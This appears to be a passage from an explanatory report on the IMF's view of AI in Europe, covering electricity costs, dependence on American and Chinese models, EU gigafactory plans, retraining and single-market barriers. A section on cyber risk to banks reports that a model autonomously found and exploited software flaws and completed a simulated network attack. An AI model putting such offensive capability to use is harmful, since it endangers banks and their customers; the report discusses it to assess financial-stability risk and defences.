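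The Dublin paper also predicts less volatile prices. An IMF background note (2025) reports that volatility could be more than five times higher without cross-border trade. But price shocks also spread between connected markets. Cevik and Zhao (2025), in *Shocked*, studied 24 EU countries between 2014 and 2024 and attributed about 73 percent of the unpredictable variation in national electricity prices to spillovers between countries. Some of that variation would have occurred without cross-border cables, because a jump in gas prices affects many countries at once. Ravazzolo, Rossini and Viselli (2025), in *Modeling European electricity market integration during turbulent times*, found that integration reduces some shocks and amplifies others. A country with a secure supply of its own may therefore take on some price instability from its neighbours, even if prices become more stable across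 Europe as a whole.

Cross-border lines deal with high prices and national shortages, but even a perfectly integrated market would not connect a data centre in west Dublin any sooner if the local substation were full. Cities with congested grids need new local lines, or data centre operators who agree to build elsewhere or use less power at peak times.

### The price gap with the United States

Before the war in the Middle East began in February 2026, European industry paid about twice as much for electricity as American industry and 50 percent more than Chinese industry, according to the IMF's July review. Taxes and levies have made up at most 40 percent of the gap with the United States, according to the Dublin paper.

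Suppose American firms pay €80 per megawatt-hour and European firms pay €160. Taxes and levies would then explain at most €32 of the €80 gap. If European governments removed all €32, their firms would still pay €128, 60 percent more than American firms. Most of the gap has other causes, notably Europe's reliance on imported gas. European gas prices rose by nearly 70 percent after the war began. Electricity prices reacted less than they had after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, partly because Europe now has more renewable power. But the war was a much bigger threat to European energy costs in 2026 than data centres were.

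Borowiecki, writing for the OECD, notes that electricity is taxed heavily compared with fossil fuels, which discourages people from switching to electric cars and heating. Lower electricity taxes would also reduce this deterrent, and the European Commission has proposed that countries cut them. The IMF supports removing charges that have little to do with the cost of supplying power, but it regards a permanent cut in value-added tax on electricity as expensive and poorly targeted.

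The drawback of a tax cut is the lost revenue. In the same review, the IMF wants euro area countries other than Germany to improve their budget balances, before interest payments, by about 3 percent of GDP in total between 2025 and 2031. Finance ministers who follow both pieces of advice will have to raise other taxes or cut spending further. A general tax cut would also benefit data centres in cities with congested grids, so operators would have less reason to build where the grid has spare capacity.

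### EU grid legislation in 2026

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a European Grids Package, which includes a revised regulation on cross-border energy infrastructure and a directive to speed up permits for grids and renewable energy. The Commission also presented eight priority projects called Energy Highways (Balkan Green Energy News, *European Commission presents Grids Package*, 2025). The package addresses weak European planning and funding, which discourage investment in cross-border lines, according to Borowiecki.

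EU energy ministers met in Luxembourg on 26 June 2026 to agree a common position on both laws, BalticWind.EU reports. Ireland made completing the package a goal of its presidency. Negotiations had to wait for the European Parliament to adopt its position, but the Irish government expected a final agreement before its term ended in December, according to eolas Magazine's *‘The European year of competitiveness’*.

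Even if the negotiators meet that deadline, the laws will do little for prices by 2030, the year used in the IMF's simulations. National governments must first write the directive into their own law, and developers must then apply for permits under it before crews can build the lines. Rules like Ireland's, which require a new data centre to bring its own power supply, can take effect much sooner.

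## Dependence on foreign AI and risks to finance: cases and expert assessments

The IMF's warnings about foreign AI and financial stability rest more on individual cases and expert judgement than on estimates. The Dublin paper does not estimate how likely Europe is to lose access to American or Chinese models, or how likely one cyberattack is to stop several banks at once. Events in 2026 make partial restrictions on access look more plausible than a complete cut-off. The cyber risk is better documented. The paper also left out the risk of a fall in AI share prices made worse by debt, which the IMF stressed three weeks later.

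### How dependent Europe is

No European company makes any of the strongest AI models. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, as the top three. *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the EU wants to triple Europe's share of the world's AI computing power to 15 percent by 2030, which implies a share of about 5 percent now. The EU's five largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage, are all American, according to a June European Commission report cited in McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

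| | Europe's position |
| --- | --- |
| Leading AI models | None of the top three |
| AI computing power | About 5% of the world total |
| Cloud services | The five largest providers are American |
| Key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property | Over 80% come from outside the EU |

The last figure, from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), covers far more than AI.

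Europe's dependence on foreign AI is risky because a few companies in two countries supply the best models, and most customers use them over the internet, so the supplier can end the service at any time. Europe also imports nearly all its coffee, but that is less risky because the coffee comes from many countries and suppliers can't take back what they have already delivered. Chips are less vulnerable to a cutoff than AI models. If an American company stopped selling them to Europe, the ones already installed would keep working for years.

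### Why no single firm pays for an alternative

The IMF argues that a European alternative could be worth its cost to Europe as a whole even though no single firm would buy it. Suppose 1,000 large firms rely on American models. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that they all lose access, and each would then lose €100 million before it could adapt. The expected loss is €5 million a year for each firm and €5 billion for all of them. If keeping a good European model in service costs an extra €2 billion a year, the firms should collectively want it, but no single firm will pay that much to avoid an expected loss of €5 million.

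Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit to people other than those who make the decision. The firms could share the cost at €2 million each, but each would do better by letting the others pay and buying the European model only if the need arose.

A European developer could in principle charge very high prices during a cut-off, which gives investors some reason to finance it in advance. But they may doubt that governments would allow such prices, and the developer would first have to survive years of competition with better models. Firms also have good reason to take cheap precautions without a subsidy. For example, a firm that designs its software to work with two suppliers' models mainly protects itself.

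### Restrictions in 2026

Developers themselves imposed the clearest restrictions. According to the IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws largely by itself. OpenAI soon announced its own models for cybersecurity, including a restricted version of GPT-5.5. By November, Anthropic was offering one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

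These limits show that access to the strongest models can depend on a foreign company's approval. They don't single out Europe, because they also apply to American customers.

Governments have also intervened. NewsIreland.EU reports that President Trump has restricted foreign access to advanced models, but does not say which models or countries are affected. China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models on computers abroad, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. A German firm could therefore keep using a Chinese model it had already downloaded, but might have to wait for newer models to be licensed.

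A complete American cut-off seems unlikely in any given year, because the developers would lose a very large market and the EU could retaliate. A trade dispute could more easily lead to delays, higher prices or a ban on selling the newest models. European firms that could buy only six-month-old models would lose some competitiveness but could keep working. None of these cases provides a basis for calculating a probability, and political relations could change quickly.

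### What could replace American models

Downloadable models are the most obvious substitute. The best are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led this group in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The lag would hardly matter for summarising documents or answering customers, but it would matter more to a company competing with American rivals to sell software or find new drugs.

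Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer and runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres. McNeil reports that it hasn't kept pace with American companies such as OpenAI or Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. Mistral would still be valuable in a crisis because having a weaker model is much better than having none.

Both substitutes need computers to run on. If American cloud companies withdrew along with the model developers, millions of Europeans would be trying to use a small number of European data centres. The shortage of computing power is probably a greater weakness than the lack of a leading European model, because data centres take years to build, while a model can be downloaded in an afternoon.

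A rough calculation shows when public money for an alternative would be worthwhile:

yearly benefit = chance of a cut-off × its length in years × output that AI adds × share of that output the alternative saves

The EU economy produces roughly €19 trillion a year, so the IMF's 1 percent productivity gain would be worth about €190 billion. Assume a 5 percent chance each year of a cut-off that lasts one year. If a European alternative would save half of AI's contribution, its benefit is:

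0.05 × 1 × €190 billion × 0.5 = €4.75 billion a year

If firms could save most of that contribution anyway by switching to downloadable models, the alternative might save only an extra tenth, and its benefit would fall to €0.95 billion. The EU plans to spend €10 billion of public money on AI data centres, or €2 billion a year if spread over five years. That would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

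The probability and the shares are invented, and the calculation leaves out what the data centres would produce in normal times. It may also understate the damage, because a bank that has let its translators go can't simply return to its old way of working when the AI stops. The bank could then lose more than it had gained from AI.

### EU plans for computing capacity

The EU's main project is to build seven *AI gigafactories*, very large data centres for developing and running AI. The official tender opened on 30 July 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC is the body through which the EU and national governments jointly buy supercomputers. It and several of its member countries will buy computing time from the companies that build the gigafactories. This partly solves the externality, because governments would pay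 for capacity that individual firms have no reason to finance.

Four of the sites must have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each, and three must have at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips and cost about €30 billion. That is up to about €50,000 per chip, including a share of the building, cooling and other equipment.

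Under the plan, the EU and national governments would provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion (DW, 2026). But Open Future found that only about €1 billion of EU money was firm, with member states expected to match it. Any further EU money depends on the 2028–2034 budget, and a dispute between governments over that budget has delayed the project, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

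Companies seem interested in building AI gigafactories. The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* reports that an informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. But the formal tender came almost 18 months after the Commission announced its AI investment programme in February 2025. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but EuroHPC announced an extension a week before the deadline. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027.

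McNeil reports that the gigafactories would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres. That is unlikely to be enough to reach the 15 percent target. Even if the world's AI computing power only doubled by 2030, Europe would need six times as much as it has now to triple its share.

A proposed law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to attract the rest. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Governments would set up special zones where developers get permits within 12 months, though faster permits would not help much where the local grid is already full. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, puts current capacity at 12 gigawatts and expects it to reach 32 to 60, with a cost of €300 billion by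 2036.

The Act also includes criteria to help public bodies judge whether a cloud service is sufficiently protected from foreign control, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). The criteria could bring European providers more customers without a direct subsidy, but public bodies might pay more for less capable services. Parliament and the member states can still amend the proposal.

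### The leaders' meeting of 13 November

EU heads of government met informally in Dublin on 13 November for what the European Council called their first strategic discussion focused on AI. A steering note prepared for them listed computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models among the technologies Europe gets from foreign providers, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). The leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, who has a commercial interest in European spending on European AI, and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for warning about the dangers of AI.

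Commission President Ursula von der Leyen estimated that Europe would need at least €500 billion for wider technological independence, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The gigafactories would account for about 6 percent of that. French President Emmanuel Macron called for European AI companies to have computing power, capital and customers within Europe. António Costa, who chaired the meeting, said the next EU budget would be decisive and wanted firms to adopt AI faster.

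EconoTimes reports that the leaders did not say how governments and private investors would share the cost. They plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, a day after the later of the two tender deadlines.

### Building at home or buying abroad

The first argument for building European alternatives is that even a mediocre one limits how much a foreign supplier can demand, because customers can leave. Von der Leyen went further on 30 November, saying that if Europe relied on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others". The Commission's June report adds that foreign governments may gain access to data that Europeans store with foreign cloud companies. Computing power in Europe would help with this. But the gigafactories will almost certainly use chips designed in the United States, so they would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies more than its dependence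 on American chips.

The case for buying AI is that most of the gains come from using it. In the calculations by Misch and colleagues, adoption explains most of the difference between countries' productivity gains, and ownership of the model is not a factor. Models become outdated within months, so a government that pays for one European model soon has to pay for another. Europe's high electricity prices also make computing there more expensive.

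Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, took a similar view in recommendations published on 30 November. He said the winner would be "the society that is best at putting AI to work" responsibly, not the region with the most powerful AI. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, wants Europe to stay open to foreign partners.

A government can combine the two by buying the best models available while paying for some computing capacity at home and keeping tested plans for switching to downloadable models. The IMF suggested something close to this in Dublin. The evidence supports such limited insurance better than a publicly funded rival to OpenAI. Protection against a cut-off is unlikely to be worth €500 billion, so the case for the programme of that size has to rest mainly on other benefits, such as new European industries.

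### How one cyberattack could stop many banks

The Dublin paper's warning about cyberattacks relies on the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), a May blog post by Tobias Adrian and two colleagues. They worry most about the technology that banks share.

Suppose each of ten banks has a 1 percent chance every month of an attack that stops its payments. If the banks use entirely different software, the chance that all ten stop in the same month is practically zero. If they all use the same program, and the attack exploits a flaw in it, all ten stop together, with a 1 percent chance each month, or about once every eight years. On average, the same number of banks stop in both cases, but customers can work around one closed bank, while ten closed at once could leave much of a country unable to pay wages or buy food.

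The damage can then spread to banks that nobody attacked. A bank expecting payments from the attacked banks may run short of cash and have to sell assets quickly, pushing down their prices. Depositors who hear that several banks have stopped working may withdraw their money from the rest.

In their longer note, Adrian and colleagues distinguish between shared software and shared suppliers. Two banks with different software can still fail at the same time if both rent computers from the same cloud company. Europe's dependence on a few American cloud companies is therefore also a financial risk, even if the United States never restricts access.

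AI shortens the time available to respond to cyberattacks. Attackers first have to find a flaw, and Mythos found thousands of serious ones unknown to the software's makers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the previous best model. The security company CrowdStrike found that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network.

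The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help. This is strong evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show that Mythos could break into a bank whose staff are watching for intruders. The IMF economists acknowledge that specialised banking software is harder to attack than widely available open-source software because outsiders can't read its code, but they expect this protection to weaken.

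Past failures show that the technical weak points exist. Adrian and colleagues cite a February 2025 outage at TARGET, the system euro area banks use to pay each other, and a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's equivalent. Both disrupted core financial markets, though neither was an AI attack.

### AI as a defence

Banks already use AI to spot unusual logins, detect fraud and sort through security alerts. It can also find flaws in software before release. Shared technology helps here because one fix can protect every bank that uses the program.

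Defenders still have the harder task. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as AI finds it, but a bank must test a fix before installing it, since a faulty update could also stop payments. Adrian and colleagues therefore recommend dividing networks into sealed sections, so that an intruder in one can't reach the others, and practising recovery. These measures are costly, and some of the benefit goes to other banks and their customers rather than to the bank that pays. This is the same externality as with European AI models, and it justifies regulation for the same reason. EU rules on digital resilience have bound financial firms since January 2025, but the IMF economists note that existing frameworks were not designed for attacks at this speed.

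Anthropic gave only selected technology and financial companies access to Mythos, for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Limiting access keeps the model away from criminals, but a European bank outside the group has to rely on others to find the flaws in its systems. For European finance ministries, getting access to the strongest models for defence may be a more urgent problem than a general cut-off.

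Finance ministers had discussed some of this before the Dublin meeting. On 9 July, the Eurogroup met with ministers from EU countries outside the euro and discussed AI and cybersecurity in finance and the conditions for developing AI in Europe. Mistral's chief executive was a guest there too. The official results record no decision on AI (Eurogroup, 2026). The Eurogroup's president, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, spoke of the capital and scale that European companies need to become "global AI champions".

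AI also poses risks to finance that don't involve attackers. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) writes that AI is moving trading and lending decisions towards real time, and that similar programs may all sell at once. Adrian wants supervisors to find out which firms use AI and how similar their trading strategies are.

### Share prices and debt

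The Dublin paper does not discuss high AI share prices or the growing debt behind AI investment, though the Dutch government raised both before the meeting. On 7 October, Georgieva warned that a shortfall in AI companies' earnings could cause "a far-reaching shock", according to the Associated Press' *IMF chief slams' cowardice to make 'tough political choices' on AI* (2026). She cited as reasons the largest cloud companies' borrowing and the large amount of American shares that investors around the world own.

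The Bank of England gave a similar warning in late November. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank also said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls.

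Debt can pass a company's losses on to its lenders. Suppose a company builds a data centre for €10 billion and its value then falls to €7 billion. If the company borrowed €2 billion, its owners bear the whole €3 billion loss. If it borrowed €8 billion, the owners lose their €2 billion and the lenders may lose €1 billion. Lenders who have lost money often lend less, including to firms that have nothing to do with AI.

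A fall would reach Europe first through savings. Take a pension fund with €10 billion, of which €3 billion is in American shares and €1 billion of that in AI companies. If the AI shares fall by half and the other American shares by 15 percent, the fund loses:

€1 billion × 0.5 + €2 billion × 0.15 = €0.8 billion, or 8 percent of its assets

Households would then feel poorer and spend less, and some employers would have to pay more into their pension schemes. European insurers and banks that own the cloud companies' bonds could also lose money. Exporters would sell less to the United States, where AI investment accounts for a large part of growth. European makers of chip machinery and electrical equipment would be especially exposed.

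In September, the Dutch government's *Geannoteerde agenda* reported that long-term government bond yields had reached levels not seen since the euro crisis, as markets absorbed more debt from governments and AI investment. If AI companies stopped borrowing, that pressure would ease and interest rates could fall, but investors might also become more cautious about heavily indebted governments.

A crash would also affect Europe's access to AI. Suppliers that can no longer raise money cheaply may increase their prices or close down, and European customers would have few alternatives. The EU's gigafactory plan would suffer too, because it relies on private investors for €20 billion of its €30 billion. But chips and half-finished data centres might become much cheaper. Governments with money in reserve could then buy computing power for far less than the €50,000 per chip implied by the current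 plan.

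## Evidence for the IMF's proposed remedies

Training for unemployed people usually helps, but modestly and only after a year or more. Completing the single market could add more to European incomes than the IMF expects from AI over five years, although economists disagree about how high the remaining barriers are. There is less evidence for the IMF's advice on tax and on AI in government. AI might ease the pressure on public debt, but the likely gain is small compared with the savings the IMF already wants.

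### Retraining and income support

The IMF wants governments to retrain people whose work AI takes over and to modernise unemployment insurance. A course can prepare a former clerk for a different occupation while benefits pay the rent.

*What Works?* (David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people. In the first year after a training programme, participants were about 2 percentage points more likely to have a job than similar people who hadn't taken part. After two years or more, the difference was nearly 7 points. Help with job search had a smaller effect, which didn't grow in the same way.

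So if 100 former clerks take a course, about seven more of them will eventually have jobs. If those jobs pay €30,000 a year, the average gain is about €2,000 a year per trainee. A €10,000 course would then take around five years to pay for itself, which makes it a reasonable investment for a 35-year-old but a doubtful one for a 62-year-old.

Most of these programmes served people who were already unemployed, often with little education. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (2005) studied workers in Washington State who lost long-held jobs in the early 1990s, a group closer to the one the IMF has in mind. A year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. Most of the gain came from technical, mathematical and scientific courses, and other courses added little or nothing.

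Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) examines an American programme that offers retraining and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some officials approve applications more readily than others, so chance partly determines who gets help, almost as in an experiment. Workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade, possibly because their new skills had gone out of date.

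That is worrying for anyone retraining because of AI. A bookkeeper who spends two years learning to program may find that AI agents now do much of a junior programmer's work. Governments can reduce this risk by paying for courses that lead to jobs with documented shortages and some physical or legally protected work. The IMF pointed to labour shortages in construction in its July review of the euro area. But few accountants will want to become electricians, and those who do may earn less at first.

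Trainees may also simply take jobs other people would have got. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested this in France with a programme that helped young, educated jobseekers find work. They randomly varied the share of jobseekers who got help in each of 235 local labour markets. People in the programme found stable jobs sooner, but the advantage was temporary and came partly at the expense of jobseekers outside the programme, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme offered job placement rather than training, and training can fill vacancies that would otherwise stay empty. But the participants were young graduates competing for the same openings, much like the people most at risk if AI reduces entry-level hiring.

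The IMF's advice does not cover those graduates well. The best evidence of harm from AI so far concerns people who never get a first job. They have no old occupation to retrain from, and in most countries they haven't contributed long enough to claim unemployment insurance. Subsidised traineeships would reach them more directly.

More generous benefits do keep people unemployed longer, which is the usual objection to them, but the effect is small. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender (2012) compared German workers just above and just below the ages at which they qualified for longer benefits. Each extra month of entitlement lengthened the average time out of work by roughly three or four days. That seems acceptable if the extra time lets people finish a useful course.

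Europe's ageing population makes these remedies harder to carry out. According to the OECD paper *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, retraining and moves between jobs may both be weaker in older societies. The paper also finds that exposure to automation is higher among younger workers and falls quickly with age, because experience tends to complement AI. If so, many of the people who need training will have decades to benefit from it.

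The EU's programme, the Union of Skills, is meant to expand vocational training and reskilling. The IMF found that it lacked binding commitments, a defined scale and clear plans for implementation.

### How a larger market could speed up AI adoption

The Dublin paper calls completing the single market urgent. It would help firms adopt AI mainly by spreading fixed costs.

Suppose an insurer has costs of €100 million a year in one country. An AI system for handling claims would save 2 percent of that, or €2 million a year, but the insurer won't buy it because it costs €3 million a year to run, connect to the insurer's databases and keep in line with national rules. If the insurer could expand into a second country of the same size and use the same system in both, it would save €4 million a year and the system would be worth buying. But if the second country's rules require a separate version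 for another €3 million a year, the insurer would lose money on both.

Large firms use AI more often than small ones, which fits this argument. But in the ECB's survey, the share of firms using AI *significantly* hardly varied with size, which fits it less well.

The other argument is that bank loans are poorly suited to young AI firms, which own little that a bank could sell if they failed. For example, ten such firms might each raise €1 million, and seven might fail, two return the money and one become worth 15 times the investment. A bank lending at 8 percent would get back €3.2 million of its €10 million, while a fund that bought shares would get €17 million. Europe relies heavily on banks, and the Dublin paper describes its capital markets as "fragmented and shallow".

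The IMF's July review estimates that removing the main financial barriers could raise EU output by around 3 percent in the long run. Most of that gain would come from easier cross-border banking, with a smaller contribution from venture capital. The IMF also estimates that a much more ambitious programme could raise EU productivity by slightly over 20 percent, but EU countries would have to lower the barriers between them to American levels and bring their domestic policies up to the best in the world. The 20 percent figure is therefore a distant upper limit that is not plausible this decade.

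Either gain would be worth having if nobody had invented AI. Whether it would do much for AI adoption is another matter. Misch and colleagues found that adoption depends mainly on wages, and their figures allow a rough check. If productivity rose by 20 percent and wages followed, the average European wage would go up by about €3.80 an hour:

0.52 × 3.8 ≈ 2 percentage points more adoption

AI adoption would rise from 18 to 20 percent of suitable tasks, and the productivity gain from AI from 1.1 to about 1.2 percent. The true effect is probably larger, because the calculation leaves out the insurer's fixed costs and the new firms that better capital markets would finance. But it suggests that the single market matters much more for overall growth than for AI.

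What's up EU's *Europe’s AI Problem Isn’t Inventing It, It’s Using It* gives a higher figure for regulation. It puts the cost of rules that slow the uptake of digital technology at 1.3 percent of the private sector's value added, or €131 billion a year. This figure covers digital technology in general, not just AI, and the article argues for deregulation.

### How high are the barriers?

Conversable Economist's *Europe's internal trade barriers* (2025) quotes an IMF estimate that trade barriers within Europe in 2020 had the same effect as a 44 percent tariff on manufactured goods, compared with 15 percent between American states. For services, the estimate was as high as 110 percent.

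Economists infer these hypothetical tariffs from a *gravity model*, which predicts trade between two places from the size of their economies, the distance between them and factors such as a common language. If actual trade across a border falls short of the prediction, they calculate the tariff that would cause the same shortfall.

The answer depends heavily on how strongly trade reacts to costs. Poitiers, Tagliapietra and colleagues (2024), at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cite research showing that regions of the same EU country trade four times as much with each other as regions in different EU countries do. Suppose that each 1 percent rise in costs reduces trade by about 4 percent. The equivalent tariff *t* is then:

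(1 + *t*)⁴ = 4, so *t* ≈ 41 percent

If trade falls by about 8 percent instead, the fourth power becomes an eighth power and *t* drops to 19 percent from the same trade data. This is one reason published estimates for goods differ so much. *What is the untapped potential of the EU Single Market?* (Bernasconi, Cordemans and colleagues, 2025), an article for the ECB, collects several of them, including those by Keith Head and Thierry Mayer and by Airaudo and others. Bloomberg's *Europe’s Own Trade Barriers Are Worse Than Trump’s, ECB Finds* (2026) reports the ECB economists' own results.

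| Estimate | Area | Goods | Services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head and Mayer | 28 EU countries, 2017 | 8% | |
| Head and Mayer | 15 older members, 2017 | 13% | |
| IMF | EU, 2020 | 44% | 110% |
| Airaudo and others | Euro area, 2020 | 60% | |
| Bernasconi and colleagues | EU | 67% | 95% |

Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, a former member of the ECB's executive board, thinks the 44 percent figure "rests on sand". His main objection, in *Europe's Internal Tariffs* (2025), is that the IMF's method counts taste as a barrier. Italians and the French mostly drink their own countries' wine, and no reform will or should change that. The method produces an implied tariff of 70 percent for food and 120 percent for textiles. He also objects that the IMF economists called their estimate an upper bound without giving a lower one, and that they averaged long-standing members with newer ones whose trade is still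 adjusting. The last objection is less convincing, since Head and Mayer's estimate is lower for all 28 countries than for the 15 older members.

Politicians have cited the IMF's estimate without the caveat. In *Claims about the EU's internal trade barriers are overblown*, glozematrix points out that von der Leyen, in her 2025 State of the Union address, said the IMF estimated that internal barriers were equivalent to a 45 percent tariff on goods. Bernasconi and colleagues agree that such figures are upper bounds. They recommend comparing EU countries with a member that already trades very freely, to show what reform could realistically achieve.

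But taste doesn't explain everything. *Uncovering the Sources of Geographic Market Segmentation* (2025) compares the prices and products available to consumers in different regions while allowing for differences in taste. Prices differ much more between European countries than within them, and the range of products differs even more. Both differ only slightly more between American states than within them. The study attributes the differences between European countries mainly to the fixed costs of entering each national market, the same kind of cost that stops the insurer in the example from using its AI system abroad.

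Barriers to trade in services matter most for AI, because AI is best at office work. Services make up nearly three quarters of the EU economy, but trade in them between EU countries was only 16 percent of GDP in 2024, about the same as services trade with the rest of the world, according to Bernasconi and colleagues. Goods trade within the EU was over 40 percent of GDP. Part of the difference would exist without barriers, because hairdressers and nurseries have to be near their customers, and many companies serve other countries through local branches, whose sales don't count as trade.

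People face barriers too. Poitiers and colleagues report that the cost of moving across an EU border is almost ten times that of moving between American states. Language must account for much of this, and AI translation may help with it more than legislation can. But governments control how quickly they recognise a foreign nurse's diploma and whether a worker who moves can keep a pension.

### The state of the reforms

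When the IMF completed its July review, the EU had started on most of this agenda and finished little of it.

| Reform | Progress | Still missing, according to the IMF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "EU Inc.", an optional company form valid in every member state | Proposed by the Commission | Predictable insolvency rules that help viable firms survive |
| Insolvency law | Directive adopted in March 2026 | Common rules on when proceedings start and which creditors come first |
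| Banking union | Common supervision of large banks | Common deposit insurance and stronger support for failing banks |
| Savings and investments union | Commission package on market integration and supervision | More long-term risk capital from pension funds and insurers |
| Moving for work | Some measures to make skills portable | Portable pensions, coordinated social security, faster recognition of qualifications |
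| AI rules | Provisional deal to postpone some duties under the AI Act | Formal adoption and more room for experiments |

EU Inc. is the most original of these ideas. It is also called the *28th regime* because it would exist alongside the 27 national systems. A founder in Tallinn could raise money in Paris and hire in Madrid without setting up a new kind of company each time, and investors would have one set of rules to learn. The insolvency gap reduces its value, because a lender who doesn't know whether a Spanish or an Estonian court will decide who gets paid first will charge more or not lend.

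Governments may never finish removing the barriers between their markets. The European Court of Auditors found that about 60 percent of the barriers to services identified in 2002 still existed in 2023. Many of them protect groups such as licensed professions or national banks, which are better organised than the people who would gain from removing them. EU Inc. partly avoids this problem because it is optional, so no country has to abolish its own company law. But it doesn't require countries to accept foreign professional licences, such as an architect's.

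Finance ministers have more influence over banking. According to the *Annotated Agenda* (2026), they were due to set priorities for an upcoming package of laws at their Dublin lunch on banks. The IMF expects most of its 3 percent gain to come from cross-border banking, although the AI session may have attracted more attention.

### Taxes on software and on workers

The Dublin paper asks governments to correct differences in how they tax capital and labour "without unduly discouraging innovation". Its evidence comes from Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024), in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, who compared marginal effective tax rates on software, computers and buildings:

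marginal effective tax rate = (return before tax − return after tax) ÷ return before tax

The calculation applies to an investment that earns just enough to be worth making. Suppose that profits are taxed at 25 percent, that investors want 5 percent a year after tax and, for simplicity, that the investment never wears out.

A building costs €100, and the owner can't deduct the cost from taxable profit. It has to earn €6.67 a year to leave €5 after 25 percent tax. The effective tax rate is (6.67 − 5) ÷ 6.67, or 25 percent.

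Software also costs €100, but the firm can deduct all of it in the first year. That saves €25 in tax, so the software costs €75 after tax. If it earns €5 a year, €3.75 remains after tax, which is 5 percent of €75. Software therefore needs to earn only €5, the same as without tax, so its effective tax rate is zero.

The firm may then choose software that earns 5 percent over a building that earns 6 percent. Buildings are a questionable proxy for jobs, though, because they include warehouses staffed by robots. The Dublin paper says tax systems can influence whether firms use AI to help workers or replace them, but its chart shows only tax rates, not how firms responded to them.

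The argument is also weaker because most firms now rent AI. A firm can deduct a subscription at once as an ordinary expense, like wages. Changing the deduction rules for purchased software would therefore affect data-centre owners more than an insurance company deciding whether to replace a clerk.

Taxes on wages probably matter more to that company. Suppose a clerk costs the employer €50,000 a year, of which €20,000 goes on income tax and social contributions, and a foreign AI service does the same work for €45,000. The firm switches and saves €5,000, while the government loses €20,000, minus a little extra tax on the firm's profit. If the clerk would have been content to work for the €30,000 of take-home pay, the country is now spending €45,000 on work it could have had for €30,000. This example overstates the loss if the clerk soon finds similar work, because the government then recovers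 its revenue and the economy gains the clerk's new output. It also overstates the loss if the contributions pay for the clerk's own pension, since they then aren't purely a tax.

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, 2020) estimates the size of this bias in the United States. It puts the effective tax rate on labour between 25.5 and 33.5 percent and the rate on equipment and software at about 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts. Its model suggests that optimal taxes on both would raise employment by about 4 percent. The paper suggests that a tax on automation might be a useful second best if governments couldn't set those taxes.

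Brollo and colleagues advise against a special tax on AI. Tax officials would struggle to define AI because it is now part of ordinary office software. A tax would also discourage helpful uses along with harmful ones, and firms could move the activity abroad. Brollo and colleagues prefer to remove tax breaks that encourage firms to replace workers and to tax capital income more effectively in general, for example by closing gaps in capital gains tax. This advice is sensible for Europe, where the IMF's main concern is that firms will adopt AI too slowly. It would also make little sense to tax AI while subsidising AI data centres.

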